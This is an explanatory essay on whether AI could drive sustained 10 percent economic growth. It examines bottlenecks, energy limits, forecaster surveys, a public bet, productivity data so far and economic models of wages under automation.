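The economy's growth rate is roughly an average of productivity growth in everything people buy, weighted by what they spend on each. When one product gets cheap, its weight tends to fall.

Suppose people spend half their money on goods that become 20 percent more efficient to produce each year, and half on services that become 1 percent more efficient. Growth begins at about 10.5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, growth falls to 6.6 percent after ten years, 3.9 percent after 20 and 2.3 percent after 30, when goods make up only 7 percent of spending. Very fast progress in half the economy therefore can't keep the whole economy growing by 10 percent a year for decades.

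Some spending may stay on human work even when machines could do it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet customers in Washington pay baristas over 17 dollars an hour. Moll and Imas mention "relational goods", where the customer wants a person, as well as messy jobs and scarce physical inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI will not create more land. The Korea Times expects longer lives to shift more workers into elderly care, so better medicine could increase the weight of slow-growing services in the economy.

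There are two good replies. First, AI might invent many new products, which can attract spending for a while. Second, people don't treat all goods as complements. Countries in an arms race may buy more weapons as weapons get cheaper, because each wants more than its rival. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion*, a post about the maximum growth rate of a robot economy, notes that there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. Such spending would keep measured output growing but do little for living standards.

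### Who would buy the output, and who would invest?

The same commenter asks whether consumers could afford the products if robots competed with them for work. Across the economy, every sale is also somebody's income, so the money to buy the output must exist. But that income may go to people who own machines and already have most of what they want. They could invest it in more machines, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that if they did only that, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse.

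The think tank regards such shortfalls as temporary, because governments and central banks can support spending. This reasoning is more convincing about a slump than about investment, because firms have to build the machines before they know how much they will sell, and for growth of 10 percent a year they have to keep doing so for decades.

Investment in the present AI boom could easily falter. The Korea Times puts spending on the AI build-out at 2.4 trillion dollars and expects a crash. Wall Street economists forecast only that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027. But The Business Times reports that a sudden fall in AI share prices would make financing harder to get and could lead rich households to cut their spending. A crash would not make the technology worse, and later investors could pick it up again, but it could easily hold growth down for several of the 15 years.

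### How much damage could cyber incidents do?

When production depends on weak links, breaking one of them does great damage. Jones therefore argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the harms arrive sooner. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws first. A single attack would also have to be enormous to affect growth for long. If it permanently destroyed 5 percent of output, an economy growing by 10 percent a year would recover in about six months. To hold growth down to 5 percent, attackers would have to destroy about 4.5 percent of output every year. Frequent attacks could do more harm by making businesses afraid to hand important work to AI. Of the five conditions, this one is the least likely to determine on its own whether 10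 percent growth lasts, leaving aside a catastrophe so large that growth rates would be a minor concern.

### Can research go faster than its experiments?

If a research project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments, it can run at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. By the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, a lasting fivefold increase in research would eventually leave technology about two-thirds more advanced than it would otherwise have been. After that, technology would grow no faster than before.

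*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows that bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. People are one possible bottleneck, because they may still have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

AI could avoid some of the waiting by replacing certain experiments with simulations, choosing the rest more carefully and running many of them at once, and a growing economy could build more laboratories. But finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years still takes ten years. Explosive progress therefore seems plausible in software well before it does in medicine, and the slower fields would then take up a growing share of spending.

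### What if people chose to work less?

Someone who starts work at 21 and gets a 10 percent raise every year earns almost four times as much at 35. Many such people might retire early or work every other year. If everyone cut their hours by 9 percent a year, output per hour could grow by 10 percent a year while output per person stayed the same. At that rate, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 15 hours within a decade.

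Output per person has grown nearly as fast as output per hour, which means that people have taken most of their past gains as income rather than free time. Gains of 10 percent a year might change that. Jones expects people to work less as they get richer, and considers it a good thing.

How much leisure reduces output depends on whether people or machines do the work. If machines can do everything, human working hours hardly matter. Leisure would slow growth most during a long period in which machines did most tasks and people did the few that limited total output. Early retirement would leave even fewer people to do those tasks, though it would also raise the pay for doing them.

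### How long could energy use grow by 10 percent a year?

People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts, according to the physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts as much of it as a flat disc of the same radius would, so the total is

> 1,360 × π × (6.37 million metres)² = about 173,000 terawatts

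That is 9,600 times as much energy as people use. With growth of 10 percent a year, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after

> ln(9,600) / ln(1.1) = 96 years

The exact figures hardly matter. If people could capture only a tenth of the sunlight, the limit would come 24 years sooner.

Waste heat sets a second limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space, which requires a higher temperature. Murphy estimates the surface temperature from

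> T = ((961 + p) / 4k)^(1/4) + 33

T is in kelvins. The 961 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre of the disc, and p is waste heat measured the same way, now about 0.14. The constant k, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 is a simple allowance for the greenhouse effect. The table applies the formula to growth of 10 percent and to Murphy's figure of 2.3 percent, roughly the historical rate.

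| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.3% | Years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the surface by 1°C | 110 | 200 | 49 |
| Waste heat warms the surface by 10°C | 1,100 | 300 | 74 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,600 | 400 | 96 |
| The surface reaches the boiling point of water | 15,000 | 420 | 101 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | 21 trillion | 1,300 | 320 |

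Solar panels on the ground add little waste heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The heat limit applies mainly to nuclear power, fossil fuels and any energy people beam down from space. Moving industry off the planet would avoid both limits, but it would extend growth by only a couple of centuries, as the last row shows.

The economics blog Noahpinion replies to an earlier version of Murphy's argument that no economist plans 400 years ahead. That is a fair reply at 2.3 percent growth a year, but at 10 percent a child born today could live to see the same limit reached.

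Physical limits would nevertheless allow several decades of such growth. After 30 years at 10 percent, energy use would be 17 times its present level, or about 0.2 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Supplying that energy would take a huge amount of construction, but South Korea's power, mining, water and construction industries grew by more than 10 percent a year for 24 years. Much faster growth would be short-lived. If energy use doubled every year along with physical output, as in AI Frontiers' estimate, it would exceed the sunlight reaching the Earth in 13 years.

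### Could output keep growing without more energy?

Output can grow faster than energy use. The energy needed per dollar of world output has been falling by about 1.1 percent a year. If that continued while output grew 10 percent a year, energy use would reach the sunlight limit after 109 years instead of 96.

Efficiency can't keep improving indefinitely either. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Eventually, growth would have to come from things that need hardly any extra energy, such as counselling, art or virtual worlds.

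Murphy considers an economy in which half of output depends on physical resources when their use stops growing. If total output then grows tenfold, that share falls to 5 percent, and another tenfold increase cuts it to 0.5 percent. At 10 percent growth, each tenfold increase takes 24 years. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

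Noahpinion replies that air is also finite and essential, yet it is free and nobody tries to corner the market. But air is free because there is far more of it than anyone wants to use, while energy would be scarce in Murphy's scenario. The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between physical goods and everything else. If it is below 1, spending moves towards the scarce physical goods, and growth in everything else adds less and less to output. With an elasticity of 0.5, and half of spending on physical goods at the start, output could at most double after energy use stopped growing, which takes seven years at 10 percent a year.

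If the elasticity is above 1, growth could go on for much longer. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky looks for a limit that would apply even then. He calculates that 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. At 10 percent, the economy would reach that size in about 1,700 years.

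Some readers objected that people could value experiences more and more without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable and considers a deliberately extreme case, in which the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of present world output, and every atom in the galaxy becomes a person for whom every second of the year is that good. At 10 percent annual growth, output would reach even this level in about 1,900 years, only two centuries after the first limit.

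## How likely do forecasters think it is?

Most forecasters think growth of 10 percent a year is very unlikely. In the most detailed survey so far, the median economist expects American output to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5 percent if AI improves rapidly. Some people who work on AI expect growth several times as fast, and a few people have bet money on very fast growth. AI's measured effect on output is still too small to show who is right.

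### A survey of economists, AI specialists and the public

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

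Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

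The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly businesses would use it. For 2025 to 2029, economists' median forecast of annual growth in total output was 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. The table compares the groups' overall forecasts with their forecasts for the rapid scenario:

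| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

With rapid AI progress, every group's median is below 4 percent for the first period, but only the economists' is for the second.

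Respondents also gave a low and a high forecast, which Karger and colleagues used to fit a probability curve for each person. From these curves, the average chance of growth above 10 percent a year in 2045–2049 is 0.9 percent for economists, 0.4 percent for superforecasters, 0.8 percent for the public and 1.4 percent for AI specialists. In the rapid scenario, the chance rises to between 5 percent (economists) and 10 percent (AI specialists).

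These probabilities may be too low because the fitted curves are normal distributions, which assign very little probability to extreme outcomes. Someone who expects growth of about 3 percent but sees a one-in-twenty chance of 20 percent could honestly give a high forecast of 5 percent. The fitted curve would then show almost no chance of growth above 10 percent.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the responses, reports that economists who expected capable AI but modest growth mostly cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some added that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

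Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them. Opinions about AI were already shifting by the time the survey closed. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

### The 15 percent bet

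In August 2026, five people bet on whether growth would take off much sooner. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill win if American output per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. They staked a total of 60,000 dollars against 240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, at odds of 4 to 1.

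Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and recovers to 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3 percent, but people are still poorer than before the slump. The peak must also be at least a year old. Without that rule, a steady boom would hardly ever qualify, because the previous peak would always be the quarter before.

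The bet is about a single very fast year, so it is weak evidence about sustained growth of 10 percent. MacAskill's side would lose even if output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033 and almost doubled.

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 20 percent. At that probability neither side expects to gain, since a 20 percent chance of winning 4 dollars offsets an 80 percent chance of losing 1 dollar. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably put the probability above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho below it, but the odds don't show how far. MacAskill could believe it is 25 percent or 80 percent, and Moll could believe it is 15 percent or 0.1 percent.

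Even this inference assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever side wins. If growth took off, the bettors might be much richer, and an extra dollar might be worth only half as much to them. The break-even probability would then be one-third. MacAskill's side would have to put the chance of a takeoff above that for the bet to be worthwhile, but Moll and Ho could accept it even if they put the chance at 30 percent. MacAskill's winnings would also go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, and he may value those dollars differently from money for himself.

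In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the disagreement is genuine and sides with Moll. But we can't infer how common either view is from five volunteers who agreed on a price.

### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

Published forecasts cover a much wider range than the survey's medians. These are some of the estimates in Cunningham's compilation of how much AI could add to annual growth:

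| Forecast | Percentage points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI affects about 5 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Businesses eventually automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could do |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | AI cuts the cost of the tasks it helps with by 30 percent |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | The upper figure treats AI as another electricity |
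| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI could do up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | AI also speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 | Investment in computing rises about fiftyfold |

The figures are not strictly comparable, and the two highest are total growth rates. A model's output also does not always match its author's opinion. For example, Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

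Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel reach very different answers from the same formula, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out:

> TFP gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

Acemoglu's inputs are 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, which give a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, which give 6.8 percent. In proportional terms, nearly half of this tenfold gap comes from the first input, the share of tasks AI could affect, and another third comes from the second, the share of those tasks that businesses would find worth automating.

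The formula can't produce growth of 10 percent a year with any inputs of this kind. Even if AI could do every task, every business used it and it cut labour costs to zero, TFP would rise by 57 percent in a decade, or 4.6 percent a year. With the extra investment that would follow, output per worker would grow by about 8 percent a year. The formula is an approximation for modest changes and, unlike GATE, leaves out AI that does research, so the answer depends partly on the choice of model.

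Forecasts also depend on whether they assume AI will keep improving. In experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) finds that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time a task takes by 8 percent. Extending that trend gives a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year. This is many times Acemoglu's estimate but far below explosive growth.

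Even people who expect very capable AI may think it will spread slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey in which the median expert expected high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but full automation of labour only by 2116. The 69-year gap seems too long for slow adoption alone to explain, and the wording of the two questions probably contributed to it. The dates also look late now, since prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s.

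Bottlenecks can matter just as much, because the gain from automating half of all tasks depends heavily on how easily the automated tasks can replace the rest.

Cunningham thinks the main disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve, but Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their respondents. In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16 percent of the total variation, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

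Both could be right about the forecasts they studied. Most economists in the survey expect rapid AI progress to raise growth by only about a percentage point, so giving it a 20 percent chance instead of 7 percent raises their overall forecast by roughly 0.1 points. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 30 percent, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by more than 3 points. The survey's scenarios are also open to interpretation, so two people who imagine "rapid" progress may have quite different machines in mind.

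Someone can expect AI to have extreme effects and still forecast modest growth. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until that happens.

### Academic economists and AI company leaders

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Karger and colleagues report that most respondents agreed on the direction of the effect but were unsure of its size. Acemoglu commented that the applications needed for large gains did not exist yet. Pete Klenow of Stanford observed that stock prices seemed to reflect expectations of large gains.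 Growth of 3 percent could count as a substantial increase, so the poll provides almost no information about how likely 10 percent is.

A newer Clark Center poll, from early 2026, covered a much shorter period. Almost 60 percent of 45 economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on inflation and borrowing costs over the next two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. That suggests they did not expect a boom by 2028, though the poll had no question about growth itself.

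AI company leaders generally give much higher figures, such as Amodei's 10 to 20 percent a year. But Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, predicted growth of only 3 to 5 percent in a 2025 interview, according to GetPodcast's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*. He expected the physical world to resist rapid change. In October 2026 he told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings that American output could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* That figure comes from Anthropic's extreme scenario, which the company does not present as a prediction.

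These leaders have an interest in high forecasts because their companies sell AI and need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, which is easier to justify if AI will transform the economy. Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30 percent growth, founded an investment fund that bets on AI. But insiders also see unreleased models, and some of what they say does not sound promotional. According to Chiang, in *Read With Me*, Amodei warned at Davos that fast growth could come with high unemployment. The answers of the AI specialists in the survey, about half of whom worked in the industry, suggest that such high forecasts are not typical even within the industry.

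### What has AI done to output so far?

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the extra construction. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has risen to about 2.5 percent of GDP, 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend. But about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards American output.

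The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer and encouraged them to spend. Including this effect, the AI boom has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Both figures are increases in the level of GDP over roughly two years, so even the larger adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

An earlier calculation by Furman, reported in Fortune (2025), made the boom look far more important. In it, investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure includes imported equipment and is not adjusted for what would have happened without the boom. Furman noted at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference.

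Building data centres raises output whether or not they make anyone more productive once finished. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

American productivity growth picked up to about 2.2 percent a year starting in mid-2022. Syverson points out that the pickup began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that the pickup mostly reflects developments before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears once it adjusts for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment.

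The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson offers the most optimistic reading. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. Later revisions show growth slowing in 2025, which weakens this claim.

Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but it did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Both findings can be true if people use AI for only a small part of their work. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 percent of American working hours in 2024. A 30 percent gain in those hours would raise total output per hour by only about 1 percent.

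Although AI use has grown since then, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) still describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives in its survey reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived.

### Why small effects fit both slow and fast forecasts

Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. If its contribution stays at that level, it will never matter much. If it doubles every year, it will reach 1.6 points in four years and pass 10 in seven. Forecasters who believe in either path would expect almost the same statistics today. They couldn't measure the 0.1 points reliably, since productivity growth changed by 0.9 points between 2024 and 2025.

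Official statistics may also miss some early gains. When a firm adopts AI, its staff spend time learning to use it and reorganising their work. Statisticians count those hours as labour but do not count the know-how as output, so productivity can at first look lower than it is. Later, when the know-how raises output, productivity growth looks faster than it is. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, and Syverson told the Clark Center that he thought it possible, even likely, with AI. Bottlenecks could also delay the gains until machines can do nearly all the tasks in a job.

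The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI while data on output and jobs have changed little. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect companies to make years from now, so they could rise long before output does. They would also rise if investors were too optimistic.

AI's small effects on growth so far are evidence against the fastest forecasts. Anyone who expected AI to have doubled American growth by 2026 was wrong, and GATE's default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027 now looks almost certain to be wrong. The small effects are much weaker evidence against rapid growth in the 2030s. On the doubling path, AI's contribution would take about four years to clearly exceed the usual ups and downs in productivity growth, and would pass 10 percentage points less than three years later.

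## What would happen to wages?

If workers kept a constant share of income, wages would grow 10 percent a year, as fast as output per worker. But if growth came from machines taking over people's work, wages could grow much more slowly, and they might fall if machines could do everything cheaply.

### Wages and the labour share

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so for small changes

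> growth of the average wage = growth of output per worker + growth of the labour share

When technology makes each worker more productive and the labour share stays the same, wages and output grow together. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* attributes today's living standards to the scarcity of labour. After the Industrial Revolution, people could build more machines but not quickly produce more workers, so wages rose.

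Automation raises output per worker but lowers the labour share, and *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that economic theory alone can't determine which effect is larger. Suppose output per worker grows by 10 percent a year for 15 years and the labour share starts at 60 percent. If the share stayed constant, wages would be 4.2 times as high. If it fell to 30 percent, wages would still double. If it fell to 19 percent, workers would do no better than with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and a constant share. Below 14 percent, they would earn less than they do now.

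The American labour share has already been falling. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though other measures put the share closer to 60 percent.

### Why new machines have usually raised wages

Suppose banks buy software that checks loan applications. The clerks who used to check them lose that work, which economists call displacement. But loans also become cheaper, and customers spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Banks may also need people for new tasks, such as investigating the software's mistakes. And if the software makes further investment worthwhile, workers in other jobs get more equipment.

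*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) shows that the average worker must gain on balance if markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, the interest rate stays constant, and investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

Suppose an economy produces 100 with a capital stock of 400, and interest and depreciation cost 10 percent of that stock. Owners of capital then receive 40 and workers receive 60. If new machines raise output to 130 and the capital stock to 500, at the same 10 percent, owners receive 50 and workers receive 80. But if everyone wants machines at once and the cost of capital rises to 15 percent, owners receive 75 and workers receive 55, so wages fall even though output has grown by 30 percent.

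Caselli and Manning accept that wages can also fall if firms gain more power to raise prices, or if production depends on something scarce, such as a rare mineral needed for robots. Their result concerns the average worker, so some groups could still lose. It also compares economies before and after they have fully adjusted, so it is of little use for predicting wages in the years in between.

### The race between automation and capital

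Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens as machines approach the point where they can do every task. In their model, output requires many tasks, and machines can do a share m of them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, their formula simplifies to

> output = A / (m² / K + (1 − m)² / L)

Here K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The formula holds as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has workers. The table applies it to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and no change in technology. One unit of capital can do the work of one person, and output and wages both start at 1.

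| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation frees workers to do more of the tasks that limit output, and wages rise. Later, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Once machines can do about 91 percent of tasks, some people compete with machines directly and earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

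More capital can delay the fall in wages. With 100 units of capital per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. At full automation it would still be 1, because extra machines could produce without workers.

The outcome therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. With the values that Korinek and Suh choose, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Their results then imply:

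| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 13% | 18% | 10% |
| more than 18% | 18% | none, after a collapse |

Wages could therefore grow by 10 percent a year along with output, but only if automation proceeded at a moderate pace and never finished. The fast capital growth also depends on cheap machines. In this model, a machine that can replace a worker costs about half what an average worker produces in a year.

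Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages and output grow at about their usual pace. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of tasks is left to people. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has made labour scarce again.

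If the wage collapses to the machine level, their parameter values put it at little more than a third of its starting level. This doesn't contradict Caselli and Manning, because the cost of capital rises. A unit of capital earns about 16 percent a year before depreciation at the start, and 50 percent under full automation. More investment would normally bring that return back down, but it can't here because each additional machine is as useful as the last.

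These simulations hold general technology fixed. When machines also do research, wages can rise again after the collapse because everyone's work becomes more productive. But if a scarce natural resource has a weight of 10 percent in production, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario.

A government could also hold automation back. In a variant of the 20-year scenario, it starts doing this after 14 years and wages keep growing, but output is eventually only a small fraction of what it could have been.

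Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic than many economists about new tasks. They treat jobs as combinations of basic mental operations, such as reading a text and judging whether it is right. Writing instructions for AI is a new job, but it uses the same operations as older ones, so a machine that can perform all of those operations could do the new job too.

### Would wages settle at the cost of a machine?

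Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages end up when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He concludes that

> wage = output per unit of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

If the computing power needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could earn 30 dollars elsewhere, firms won't pay an accountant more than 30 dollars an hour. But they will bid the wage up to nearly that much, because each hour of human work frees up 30 dollars' worth of computing. Wages therefore don't fall to zero just because a machine can do the job.

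The labour share falls towards zero because computing power, unlike the number of people, can grow without limit. If the capacity of Nvidia's chips kept doubling every ten months, Trammell and Korinek's 10 million virtual researchers would grow in number to match the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers in about seven years. If AI did all essential work, the labour share in Restrepo's model could then be at most a half, and five years later at most 1.5 percent. These limits would apply only once robots were available too, because chips alone can't do physical work such as bricklaying.

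Wages can keep rising if computing power also does research. With β measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find, Restrepo's growth formulas imply

> wage growth = output growth / (1 + β)

With β at 3.1, wages would grow about 2.4 percent a year if output grew 10 percent a year. Workers would get roughly the pay rises they are used to while the economy doubled every seven years.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize total output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone.

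The argument works only if workers and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land, energy and factories, and it would have to compete for them with the AI economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers lose out because of this competition, since their old wages depended on cheap capital. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which seems more plausible for energy than for land. The argument also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal.

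The path wages take depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though pay falls for particular groups at times. If software is the limit and computing power is plentiful, each breakthrough can let firms automate a kind of work all at once. Workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable then suffer a sudden pay cut, because they have no better-paid work to move to.

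Some jobs might stay human because people want a person to do them. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, lists sport, art, religion and the oversight of AI among the possibilities. Restrepo thinks wages have a ceiling even in these jobs, because AI with enough computing power could make up for not being human. An AI therapist that is always available and knows everything about a patient might win over people who now insist on a human.

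If he is wrong about this, wages could eventually grow as fast as output. Suppose people always spent 10 percent of their income on services they wanted from a human, and machines did everything else. If the labour share fell from 60 to 10 percent, wages would at first fall to a sixth of their original level. They would then grow with output, and at 10 percent a year they would pass their original level after about 19 years.

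### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates what could happen to American wages much sooner. Its model divides work into tasks, and each task into many instances, such as the review of one contract. AI can help a worker with an instance or perform it alone. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers.

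The inputs for 2030 are:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

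The value of 0.5 for new tasks resembles recent history. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but appeared only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017.

To a first approximation, the model gives

> wage change = (share of work done with AI × gain) − (capital share / labour share) × rise in the cost of capital

with all changes measured against an economy without AI. In the substantial scenario, the first part is 12 percent of work times a gain of 45 percent (in logarithms), or 5.4 percent. The cost of capital rises by about 4.5 percent, which takes away 3 points. That leaves 2.4 percent, close to the 2.1 percent in the full simulation.

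The full results for the start of 2030 are below. Output, wages and labour income are relative to the path without AI.

| Outcome | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
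| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn almost nothing extra. The average wage of people with jobs rises by 9.7 percent, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs.

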